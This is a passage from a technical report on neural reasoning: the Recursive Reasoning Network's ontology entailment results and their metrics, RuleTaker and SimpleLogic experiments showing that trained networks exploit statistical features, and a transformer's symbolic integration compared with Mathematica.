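They wrote this in the paper on their second system, the Recursive Reasoning Network, which appeared in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. It starts from a formal problem. Let $\Sigma$ be a fixed set of rules, $D$ any database with at most $k$ facts, and $\ell$ any fact or negated fact. The goal is a network $N$ for which

$$N(D, \ell) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Sigma \cup D \vDash \ell$$

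This is a demanding goal, because "if and only if" asks for soundness and completeness on every database up to size $k$. (The paper also allows versions of entailment with the closed-world assumption.)

Training can't enforce such a condition, so the network instead outputs a probability, which Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz define as the probability that the statement is true given the rules and the database. They chose "true" over "entailed" so that the network would also make a prediction when the rules don't settle whether the statement is true. As a result, some of the paper's tests measure correctness by truth and others by entailment.

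The network begins with a random embedding for every individual and reads the facts one at a time, in any order. For each fact, a small trained network specific to that fact's relation updates the embeddings of the individuals involved. After several passes through the facts, the system answers questions from the embeddings alone.

The apple story shows why the network needs several passes over the facts. Suppose it processes holds(mary, apple) before isAt(mary, kitchen). At the first fact, Mary's embedding does not yet contain her location, so the update can't pass it on to the apple. The second fact changes Mary's embedding but not the apple's. Information about the kitchen can reach the apple's embedding only when the network processes the first fact again. A longer chain may need more passes, and Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz say that the number depends on the dataset, whereas forward chaining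 doesn't require the number of passes to be set.

The starting embeddings are random, so the network can't memorize facts about particular names, and it works on databases it has never seen. But it trains on a single ontology and needs retraining to reason with another.

Each of its training sets has 5,000 small databases that share an ontology. One set consists of generated family trees of up to 26 people. The facts are everyone's gender and who is whose parent, and the network must infer 28 other relations, including distant ones such as second cousin. A symbolic program computed the answer key. Other sets contain extracts from DBpedia and Claros, with 200 individuals per extract, or databases about countries and the regions they lie in.

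### The value of answering "no"

The family trees produce far more false statements than true ones. In a tree of 12 people there are 144 ordered pairs (counting each person paired with themselves), and 28 relations make 4,032 questions, almost all with the answer "no". The test set of 500 trees has about 118,100 true inferable relations and 8.1 million false ones. A program that always outputs "no" therefore reaches an accuracy of

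$$\frac{8{,}100{,}000}{8{,}100{,}000 + 118{,}100} \approx 98.6\%$$

The Recursive Reasoning Network reached 99.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.976. The trivial program's F1 score is zero, so the network clearly learned a lot about families.

The results for single relations show what kind of errors remain. The paper does not list precision, which can be calculated from the F1 score and recall.

| | Accuracy of always "no" | Accuracy of the network | Recall | F1 | Precision |
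|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 97.5% | 100.0% | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.98 |
| Brother | 98.2% | 99.6% | 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.83 |
| Girl second cousin | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.79 |
| Boy second cousin | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.62 |
| All 28 relations | 98.6% | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.95 |

The network comes close to completeness on these trees, and almost all its errors are false positives. An average test tree has about 23 people and 236 true inferable relations. The network outputs nearly all of these and about eleven false ones, whereas forward chaining outputs exactly the 236. More than a third of the boys the network identifies as someone's second cousin are not, although its accuracy on that relation rounds to 99.9%.

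The errors don't simply grow with reasoning depth. The F1 score for great-grandfather, which requires following a chain of three parent relations, is 0.989, well above the score for brother.

Most stated facts are positive and most inferable ones are negative. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz argue that the network can't exploit this imbalance because the same small networks predict both kinds. That does prevent the network from treating every inferable statement as false, but accuracy is still uninformative because answering "no" when in doubt works well when 98.6% of the answers are "no".

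The F1 score has a similar weakness when most answers are "yes". In the Claros test, 7.5 million of the 10.8 million inferable relations are true, so a program that always outputs "yes" would score 0.82. The network scored 0.997 on Claros and 0.962 on DBpedia.

The DBpedia and Claros tests contain few false statements, and many of them are probably easy to reject. Both datasets state only positive facts, so the researchers made false statements by taking true ones and replacing one of the two individuals at random, which can produce a statement that a river is someone's spouse. An extract of 200 individuals with 518 relations allows 20.7 million possible statements, of which on average about 755 are stated or follow from the rules. The test includes about 735 false ones per extract. A network that wrongly accepted only one false statement in a thousand would pass this test easily, but if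 asked every possible question, it would produce more than 20,000 false facts alongside the 755 true ones. The family-tree test does not have this problem because it covers every pair.

Accuracy on class membership was at least 99.8%, but this is mostly evidence about one-step inference. According to Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, most class-membership conclusions depend on a single fact.

### Facts that are true but do not follow

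The databases about countries contain questions that the rules can't answer. In the harder versions, some countries have no stated region, and the network receives only facts about their neighbours. If Luxembourg is in Western Europe and borders Belgium, then Belgium is probably in Western Europe too. The paper points out that this inference is not valid, because the same step from France to Spain gives the wrong region. The answer key still contains the true regions of these countries. The network's F1 score for locations was 0.987 in one version and 0.930 in the hardest.

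Answering "yes" to a true but unentailed statement is an error under the formal definition that opens the paper, but a success under the paper's definition of the network's output. The score combines correct deductions with good guesses, so it can't show how well the network does at either one.

To test how the network handles missing information, the researchers removed one fact from each of the 500 test extracts of DBpedia, choosing facts that a symbolic reasoner could not derive from the rest. The network recovered 169 of them (33.8%), and 38.4% in the same test on Claros. A sound reasoner would correctly score zero, because the missing facts are not entailed. The network's score therefore measures plausible guessing. A fair assessment would also need the share of false statements the network accepts, since a network that answers "yes" to everything would recover every missing fact.

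In a further test, the researchers created a contradiction in each extract by adding the negation of one of its facts. The network's answer matched the original fact in 88.4% of cases on DBpedia and 96.2% on Claros. The original was always the positive statement, because these databases state no negative facts, so a program that ignored every negated fact would have scored 100%. The network had also seen no stated negative facts in these databases during training. The result shows that the network can still give answers when a database contains a contradiction, but it is weak evidence that the network can identify which of two conflicting facts is right.

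Still, Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz have a strong practical case. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, because they can't all be true in any situation and so no conclusion has a counterexample. One data-entry error can therefore make a strict reasoner useless for the whole database, and large databases contain many errors. On the corrupted data, the network's total accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 points. Altering one fact among several hundred could hardly have lowered it much, but it might have stopped a symbolic reasoner altogether. Missing entries are as common as errors. A sound reasoner gives no suggestions to a curator trying to fill gaps in a catalogue, so a system that finds a third of the missing entries is useful.

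That curator would need to know which outputs are guesses, because a guess has to be checked, while a conclusion that follows from the database is as reliable as the database itself. The Recursive Reasoning Network outputs a single probability for both, so a value of 0.9 may mean that a statement probably follows from the database or that it is probably true for other reasons.

*Lattice-preserving ALC ontology embeddings with saturation* (2023) tests its method separately on entailed and plausible facts. For entailed facts, the researchers measured how high the system ranked a correct statement about an individual's class among the alternatives. For plausible facts, they deleted 30% of the "every A is a B" statements from an ontology of genes and one of foods, then measured how high the system ranked the deleted statements set aside for testing. Without a cut-off, a ranking does not show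 which statements are entailed.

### Later systems

Researchers have since tried to build networks that work on more than one ontology. One approach, described in a survey by Singh and colleagues, treats each fact as a short text and replaces all names with names from a fixed list, so that a memory network like those tested on bAbI can learn patterns that don't depend on the subject. The network then answers questions about ontologies it has not seen, but it takes in at most 1,000 facts at a time. Another approach trains a network to translate a set of facts into the conclusions that follow from them.

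Geometric methods represent a class as a region of space. In BoxEL, every class is a box and every individual is a point. The box for fathers can be the overlap of the boxes for parents and males, and "every father is a parent" is true if the box for fathers lies inside the box for parents. Training moves the boxes to fit the ontology's statements. If the training error reaches zero, the boxes and points describe a situation in which every statement in the ontology is true, which the survey calls a theoretical guarantee of soundness.

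In this report's terms, BoxEL's guarantee is closer to completeness. BoxEL produces one arrangement of boxes that satisfies the ontology. Any statement the ontology entails is true in every such arrangement, so it is true in this one. The boxes may also show statements that the ontology does not entail. For example, if the box for violinists happens to lie inside the box for parents, every violinist is a parent in that arrangement, even if the ontology does not mention violinists having children.

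Some systems use learning only to speed up a symbolic reasoner. A tableau reasoner checks whether an ontology is consistent by trying to build a situation in which all its statements are true. For a statement of the form "A or B", it tries one option and returns to the other if the first leads to a contradiction. A trained model can suggest which option to try first. A bad suggestion slows the reasoner down but can't lead to a false conclusion, since the reasoner still does all the checking. Singh and colleagues report that this made a reasoner called JFact one to two orders of magnitude faster. This matches the speedup claimed for NeTS, without any loss of exactness.

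Few of these systems have been tested under the same conditions. The Semantic Reasoning Evaluation Challenge (SemREC) began in 2021 to provide a shared test. According to the *Preface* to its 2022 edition, existing symbolic methods either scaled badly or covered only part of OWL 2, and neural methods could not yet handle the most expressive languages. The neural entries that year could not be compared with one another because one answered yes-or-no questions about whether a statement follows from an ontology, while another predicted missing links and reported how often the right answer was among its top candidates. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2023), in *Evaluating Different Methods for Semantic Reasoning Over Ontologies*, entered several embedding methods in the 2023 challenge and described such reasoners as faster but approximate. A later paper by Singh, Tommasini and colleagues, *Benchmarking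 Neuro-Symbolic Description Logic Reasoners*, still argues that the field needs a way to compare its systems.

*A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, by Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, covers literature up to February 2026 and analyses 63 studies. It found 83 datasets in use and too little testing of whether outputs are logically correct. It uses "reasoning" for both deduction from explicit statements and prediction of missing facts, because the literature does. One system in the review, EBR, retrieves all the individuals that fit a description, and its designers compared its answers with those of symbolic reasoners. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. If a symbolic reasoner lists ten mothers and a network lists nine of them and one other woman, the similarity is 9/11, or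 0.82. Unlike accuracy, this measure does not count the thousands of people whom both systems leave out.

The trade-off between expressive rules and exact answers was still unresolved in August 2026. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) notes that neural learners in this field either give up classical entailment or handle only a simple logic. It instead compiles an expressive ontology into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations through which a network can train. In one experiment, a network takes pictures of handwritten digits and outputs probabilities for what each one is. The circuit adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that the ontology and the training labels allow, and training raises this total. The rules stay fixed, and the network learns only to recognise the digits.

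This arrangement also allows a shortcut. If the labels show only that the second digit is one more than the first, 3 and 4 fit as well as 7 and 8, so a network that settles on one of these readings can satisfy every rule and still misread the pictures. The paper's remedy is to train a mixture of networks, one for each way of justifying the answer, so that the system keeps all the consistent readings and gives each its proper probability.

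## RuleTaker and SimpleLogic: applying stated rules

Networks trained on CLUTRR or on an ontology have to learn the rules as well as apply them, so a wrong answer can come from either task. RuleTaker separates the two by including the rules in every problem. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built it at the Allen Institute for AI for *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, to test whether a network can draw the right conclusions from English rules it has never seen.

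### RuleTaker

One of their problems includes the premises that Bob is big and round, that big people are rough, that rough people are green, and that anyone young and round is kind. "Bob is green" follows in two steps. "Bob is kind" does not follow, because no premise implies that Bob is young, so the right answer under the closed-world assumption is "false". A later version of the data adds a third answer, "unknown", as described in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021).

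A program generates up to 16 random facts and 9 random rules, derives everything that follows by forward chaining, picks true and false statements in equal numbers and converts it all into simple English. Each rule has at most one placeholder, so the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent can't occur. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to label each statement true or false. RoBERTa is a transformer, a network in which each word's representation can draw on every other word's. They made training sets with different maximum depths and tested each network on problems up to depth five. The accuracies in per cent were:

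| Deepest training problem | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the statement is a given fact) | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

The network trained on depths up to three lost almost no accuracy at depths four and five, which is good evidence of systematic generalisation. Some scores in the other rows are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most deep questions in the test have the answer "true", and the network trained only on given facts had learned to output "false" for everything else.

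Clark and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the right premises. They took 5,904 true statements from problems without negation, removed one sentence at a time from each problem, and ran the network on the nearly 114,000 altered versions. In 20,746 of these, every proof needed the missing sentence, so the correct answer changed to "false". The network changed its answer in 81% of these cases and kept answering "true" in the rest. Its accuracy over all the altered problems was 96.3%, because most removals left the correct answer unchanged and the network almost never changed its answer in those cases.

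The results on problems written by people were also mixed. On a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly, one of the networks trained on inference got one question wrong and the others made no mistakes. On the largest of four sets of rules about electrical circuits, the network trained to the greatest depth scored 76.7%, while the one trained only to depth one scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures involved a type of question that the generator rarely produces, and Clark and colleagues warned that a generator can leave such blind spots.

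Clark and colleagues use "soft" reasoning to mean that the network handles looser wording than a theorem prover accepts but does not guarantee correct answers. After training on rules that crowd workers had rephrased, the network scored 98.8% on new rephrasings. In one of these, Charlie has green teeth, and the answer key counts Charlie as green. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance conflicts with strict deduction. They also leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'" and claim only that it reproduces the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner. Elsewhere, though, they write that transformers "can reason with rules expressed in language".

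### SimpleLogic

Two years later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether a network can reproduce a formal reasoner's answers beyond the generator that supplied its training problems. Their benchmark, SimpleLogic, removes nearly everything that makes RuleTaker's language difficult. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and the rules are definite clauses, which have the form

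$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \rightarrow B$$

with one to three conditions and one conclusion. Each letter stands for an adjective from a list of 150, so a rule might be "If tender, then homely". The adjectives are only labels, and nothing follows from their ordinary meaning. A problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and asks whether one adjective is true of Alice. The depth ranges from zero to six. There are no placeholders, so a program only has to check whether all of a rule's conditions are already among the known facts.

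### Weights set by hand

Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT, a transformer similar to RoBERTa, is capable of solving these problems. The version they used has twelve layers. In each layer, an attention stage lets every position in the text collect information from the others, and a small network then processes each position separately. They chose the parameters themselves so that the layers carry out forward chaining:

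1. The first layer converts each rule into a list with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. A slot contains 63 numbers that identify an adjective and one number for its truth value. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are always true, and dummy conditions that are always true fill any empty slots.
2. In the next layer, attention matches each condition with the conclusions that have the same adjective and copies their truth value. The copy is inexact. It lies between 0.8 and 1 if some rule or fact has established the adjective, and between 0 and 0.2 if not.
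3. The small network adds up a rule's three copied values to get $s$ and gives the conclusion the truth value

$$10\,\big[\max(0,\, s - 2.3) - \max(0,\, s - 2.4)\big]$$

If all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any of them fails, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is exactly 0. Each round therefore removes the copying errors, so they don't accumulate. The remaining layers repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same parameters, and the last one also reads off the answer. A network with $n$ layers can carry out $n-2$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues programmed the twelve-layer version, and it solved every problem up to depth ten.

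The proof establishes that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

### Two ways to draw a problem

Drawing problems uniformly from the whole space would be useless for training, because more than 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers:

- Rule-Priority first chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules there will be, then draws the facts and rules at random, and finally computes the answer by forward chaining.
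- Label-Priority first decides which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules that agree with this.

Suppose a problem has the facts B and C and the rules B → E, B ∧ C → F and A ∧ B → D. Rule-Priority might draw these facts and rules and then derive E and F but not A or D. Label-Priority might first label A and D false and the rest true, then draw the same facts and rules, which are consistent with those labels. Both samplers can produce every problem in the space, but with different probabilities.

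Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of BERT, starting from its ordinary pretrained parameters, on each sampler's problems. Each set had 560,000 problems, 80,000 for each depth, including those held back for testing. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
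| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic don't depend on the sampler, so a network that had learned the correct procedure would do equally well on problems from both samplers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason", meaning that it does not compute the correct answer for every problem in the problem space.

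Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this. The resulting network scored 95.6% at depth six on a mixed test, but its accuracy at that depth fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues altered Label-Priority slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

BERT could score well without forward chaining because simple statistics of a problem, such as the number of rules, correlate with its answer. Definite clauses are monotonic, so adding a fact or rule can create new conclusions but never removes one. A problem with more rules therefore tends to have more true statements, which makes the question more likely to be about one of them. The answer was "true" for 49.9% of the Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

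Zhang and colleagues call a quantity like this a statistical feature. It is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, but it comes from the logic itself rather than from careless data collection. Other statistical features include the number of facts and what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule of length one. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a higher branching factor makes the answer "true" less likely.

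Monotonicity guarantees only that adding a rule to a problem will not turn a true answer false. The correlation across a collection of problems is strong but not guaranteed, since someone could deliberately build a collection without it. Monotonicity's guarantee does not hold for RuleTaker problems with negation. For example, the rule "if someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly" stops applying to a bird once an added fact makes it abnormal.

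To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of Rule-Priority. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until half of the remaining answers were "true". At depth six, the network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original test but 88.3% on the balanced one. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. This is slightly too strong, because a network trained on balanced data also did worse on the balanced test (94.4%) than on the original (97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably a little harder in themselves. But its drop was much smaller, 2.6 points rather than 7.2. It was also more accurate on Label-Priority at depth six (68.1% rather than 57.3%), though it still did far worse there than on Rule-Priority.

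### Can all the features be removed?

Zhang and colleagues argue that no one can remove all of these features, for two reasons. One is that there is no complete list of them, and some may be too complicated for a person to think of. The other is the cost of balancing several at once, because combinations of features predict the answer better than single ones. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and $p$ is above one half, balancing them means discarding "true" problems until they are as few as the "false" ones. That keeps a fraction $2(1-p)$ of the data, so the sampler has to generate

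$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems. These are their figures for one combination of features:

| Feature of the problem | Share of "true" answers | Problems to generate, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor near 2.7 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Balancing the number of rules alone, for up to 80 rules, required generating 5.6 million problems. Extending the range to 110 rules would have required more than ten times as many.

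Balancing a dataset by discarding problems is wasteful. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* avoids most of this waste by editing problems into near-copies with the opposite answer, as an earlier section described. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019, where zero means no linear relation. The correlation between the number of times the queried word appears and the answer fell from 0.431 to 0.078. But no one can list every feature that might correlate with the answer, and the researchers concede that more complicated structural features remain.

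### Training on steps

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and added two networks trained on derivations as well as answers. Both started from BART, a pretrained transformer that generates text. WP-BART learned to write a whole proof, ending in "true" or "false". SIP-BART learned to output only the next rule to apply. An ordinary program checks whether the rule's conditions are among the known facts. If they are, it adds the conclusion to the facts and passes the updated problem back to the network. If not, it leaves the facts unchanged and has the network choose another rule. The network determines when to stop and what the final answer is.

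These are their accuracies in per cent, averaged over all depths:

| Trained on → tested on | BERT, answer only | WP-BART, whole proof | SIP-BART, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority → Rule-Priority | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rule-Priority → Label-Priority | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| Label-Priority → Label-Priority | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Label-Priority → Rule-Priority | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

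The BERT column confirms the original finding. SIP-BART avoided the failure almost completely, but WP-BART did not, so writing out a derivation was not enough by itself.

WP-BART's errors also show how a shortcut can raise accuracy on hard problems. The version trained on Label-Priority scored 65.5% on Rule-Priority problems of depth three and 76.5% on those of depth six. But 76% of the depth-six problems have the answer "false", and the network identified only 3% of the true statements, so it answered "false" almost every time. The rise from 53.0% to 69.2% in the last row of Zhang and colleagues' results probably has the same cause.

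SIP-BART succeeds partly because it divides the work between a program and a network. The program guarantees that every fact it adds follows, and the network's task, finding a rule whose conditions are all on the list, looks the same at every depth. The network also trained on about four million single steps, far more examples than there were problems. In the most common of the remaining errors, the network left out one or more conditions when writing a rule. Other errors came from BART's knowledge of English, which led it to swap words for synonyms. In one case it wrote a rule with "courageous" where the problem had "fearless". In another, it derived that someone was adorable and then output "true" when asked whether they were cute. The program did not catch this error because the network gives the final answer. Letting the program decide whether the queried fact is on the list would prevent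 it. For problems this simple, though, a program could also choose the rules, as forward chaining does, and Enström and colleagues do not claim that their system competes with specialised solvers.

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a different result for whole derivations. They trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on Rule-Priority problems of up to 20 adjectives and 40 rules, with forward-chaining derivations. It scored 100% on Rule-Priority and 99.9% on Label-Priority, with no program checking its steps. The same kind of network did much worse without derivations. Several differences between the experiments might explain why this network succeeded and WP-BART did not. WP-BART's proofs ran backwards from the question, and Enström and colleagues suspect that it had trouble learning to represent the failed search behind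 a "false" answer. György and colleagues generated new problems throughout training, and their derivations repeat the full list of known facts after each step, so the next step needs only that list and the rules.

### The network, the training or the score

Zhang and colleagues' hand-set parameters let a transformer compute the answers up to depth ten, so their results don't show that transformers are incapable of it. Later experiments suggest that training can also find something close to a correct procedure. In the 2026 study of edited problems, networks with 8 to 128 layers trained on Rule-Priority and answered Label-Priority questions directly, without writing out steps. For problems within the depth they had trained on, networks with enough layers were about as accurate answering directly as when they wrote out their steps. The researchers could also tell from the deeper networks' internal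 values which intermediate statements were provable, which is some evidence of forward chaining inside the network. At depths seven to twelve, writing out steps remained more accurate. Some limit of this kind is expected, because the hand-set network also needs a layer for every round, and complexity theorists have good reasons to think that no fixed number of layers can solve all such problems exactly.

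The same study offers a stronger argument against training on answers alone. Direct answers improved most when the network also learned to write derivations, even though it could not use them when answering. This raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems within the trained depth by an average of 18.9 points. Balancing the data by editing added another 7.1 points in networks with this extra training, but nothing on average in networks without it. The researchers suggest that a network that has relied on shortcuts has little else to learn from when they disappear.

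György and colleagues blame a more general feature of machine learning: training aims at a low average error over some distribution of problems. They point out that a sampler can cover a whole space of problems without providing the information a network needs. For example, the rules "the left number is at least as large as the right" and "the left number is larger than the right" give different answers only when the numbers are equal. If the numbers have 50 binary digits, that happens about once in $10^{15}$ random pairs, so after a billion examples a learner has almost certainly seen no pair that distinguishes the rules. Its accuracy on further random pairs will be practically perfect whichever rule it has adopted. Zhang and colleagues had found it puzzling that BERT failed although its training data could contain any problem in the space. The example makes this much less puzzling, because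 what matters is how often the informative problems occur.

György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the SimpleLogic researchers, who set a transformer's parameters to solve a logic problem exactly and found that ordinary training on examples can destroy the solution. György and colleagues propose that researchers aim instead for exact learning, which requires a correct answer on every input. They accept that their own network, which scored 99.9%, does not meet this standard, and that checking whether a network meets it is very hard.

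*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer that writes out its steps on problems made of chains and is rewarded only for its final answer. The paper proves that if the training data include enough easy problems, the probability that each step is valid approaches 1, whatever distribution the test problems come from. "Reason" in the title means taking valid forward steps, which is close to the logician's sense, although each step is only probably valid.

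Whatever its cause, the failure makes accuracy on one sampler weaker evidence of inference. BERT's 95.5% at depth six accurately measured its performance on Rule-Priority problems, but gave no indication that its score would fall to 57.3% on problems drawn from the same space in a different way. Scores also vary less between runs on the training sampler than on other samplers. A network trained on Label-Priority scored 66.9% on depth-one Rule-Priority problems in the original study and 92.5% in the Swedish replication, although both networks scored at least 99.8% on depth-one Label-Priority problems.

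Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, but their results leave open the possibility that it has partly learned to. The network trained on Rule-Priority scored at least 99.3% on Label-Priority problems up to depth two. It may have learned to chain one or two rules fairly reliably while relying more on statistics for longer chains. It could also have scored well by using statistical patterns that the two samplers share.

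RuleTaker and SimpleLogic problems can also differ in the words they use. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) includes a test on SimpleLogic problems in which strings of random characters replace the adjectives. Valid inference doesn't depend on the names, but Lazić, Fowl and colleagues found in *To See the Unseen* (2026) that transformers trained on problems like Rule-Priority's, with written steps, failed when a problem used names that never occurred in training. They traced part of the cause to the lists of numbers that represent words. During training, the lists for unused words become almost identical, so the network can hardly tell two new names apart. They solved the problem by adding a component that copies words directly from the input, using training data with many different names, and either freezing the lists or resetting them from time to time.

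## Symbolic integration: a transformer against Mathematica

RuleTaker and SimpleLogic problems have yes-or-no answers, so a network can guess them correctly by luck. The answer to an integration problem is a formula, which is much harder to guess, and a program can check it without an answer key. In 2019 two researchers at Facebook AI Research trained a transformer to write out integrals, and it scored higher than Mathematica, a leading computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas by exact rules).

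### Finding an integral and checking one

Integrating a function $f$ means finding a function $F$ whose derivative is $f$. Differentiation, the reverse operation, is mechanical because calculus has a rule for each way of building a formula from smaller parts, and the rule gives the derivative of the whole from those of the parts. Integration has no such complete set of rules. Techniques such as substitution and integration by parts turn one integral into another, but the new integral is not necessarily easier.

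For $x^3 \sin x$, the technique of integration by parts works if one applies it three times, and the result is

$$F(x) = (3x^2 - 6)\sin x - (x^3 - 6x)\cos x$$

To check this, one differentiates the two products in turn:

$$\big[6x\sin x + (3x^2 - 6)\cos x\big] + \big[(x^3 - 6x)\sin x - (3x^2 - 6)\cos x\big]$$

Everything cancels except $x^3 \sin x$. An integral is therefore its own certificate, an object that a simple program can use to confirm that an answer is right. Some logic problems, covered in the next section, also have certificates.

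An elementary function combines arithmetic with exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Its integral need not be elementary, as with $e^{x^2}$ and $\log(\log x)$. In *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019), a review of the Facebook work, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that all but very simple functions usually have no elementary integral, and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. To check a proposed integral $F$ of $f$, a program must determine whether $F' - f$ simplifies to zero. No algorithm can always do this, but it is often straightforward in practice. Finding $F$ is harder. Modern systems base the search on the Risch algorithm, whose full description takes more than 100 pages, and none of them implements all of it.

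### Integration as translation

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, treated integration as translation. They wrote each operator before its operands, so that $2 + 3 \times (5 + 2)$ becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets. A six-layer transformer takes the sequence for $f$ and outputs a sequence for the integral $F$, one symbol at a time. They expected pattern recognition to help, since someone who recognizes the form $yy'/\sqrt{y^2+1}$ can guess that the integral contains $\sqrt{y^2+1}$.

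Training a network this way requires millions of solved problems. Lample and Charton built three generators, which together produced 80 million pairs:

- The forward generator makes a random function and asks SymPy, a free computer algebra system, to integrate it. It discards the function if SymPy fails. This gave 20 million pairs, with an average of 19 symbols in the problem and 50 in the solution.
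- The backward generator makes a random function, differentiates it, and uses the derivative as the problem and the original function as the solution. This gave 40 million pairs, with an average of 70 symbols in the problem and 21 in the solution.
- The by-parts generator makes two random functions $F$ and $G$ with derivatives $f$ and $g$. If the collection already contains the integral of $fG$, the formula $\int Fg = FG - \int fG$ gives a new solved problem. This gave 20 million pairs, with an average of about 18 symbols in the problem and 26 in the solution.

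Each random function has at most 15 operations and contains only the variable $x$, whole numbers from −5 to 5, the four arithmetic operations and fifteen standard functions. Lample and Charton estimate that there are about $10^{34}$ possible expressions, so the network cannot have memorized more than a tiny fraction of them.

The transformer generated several candidate answers to each problem with beam search, which keeps the 10 or 50 most probable partial formulas at each step instead of only the best one. SymPy then differentiated each finished candidate, and the problem counted as solved if any derivative matched the original function.

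Lample and Charton compared the transformer with commercial systems on 500 problems. Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem, Maple solved 67.4% and Matlab solved 65.2%. The transformer's top answer was right 98.4% of the time, and one of its ten best answers was right 99.6% of the time, usually in less than a second. More time would hardly have helped Mathematica. It reached 84.6% with three minutes per problem, and would have reached only 86.2% even if it had solved every problem on which it ran out of time.

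The paper concludes that the transformer is more accurate than Mathematica and Matlab, but does not claim that the network derives integrals by rules. It also acknowledges that SymPy, not the network, checks whether a solution is valid. This check matters more for the paper's other task, solving differential equations. On second-order equations, the transformer's top answer was right 40.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for Mathematica. When the transformer generated 50 candidates and a symbolic program picked out a correct one, accuracy rose to 81.0%.

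### Where the 500 problems came from

Davis called the result impressive but argued that the claim to outperform Mathematica was "very much overstated", because the test problems had built-in biases.

All 500 problems came from the backward generator. Lample and Charton chose it because forward problems are, by construction, ones that a computer algebra system can solve. But backward problems are guaranteed to have an elementary solution made from the transformer's own list of symbols. They are also unusually long compared with their solutions, because a derivative is normally much longer than the function it came from. The derivative of $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$, for example, is a product of four factors, the longest of which is as long as the original function. Davis concludes that the transformer is very good at finding the short integral of a very long expression, a kind of problem that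 Mathematica's developers had little reason to care about.

One of the paper's own examples supports this. The problem is

$$\int \frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}\,dx$$

The transformer gave the correct answer, $\sin^{-1}(4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)$, but neither Mathematica nor Matlab found a solution. The polynomial under the root is $1 - (4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)^2$ with the square multiplied out, which hides the pattern. Once Lample and Charton rewrote it with the square intact, Mathematica solved the problem too. The transformer had been trained on millions of derivatives from the same generator, so it had been trained on many more expressions in expanded form.

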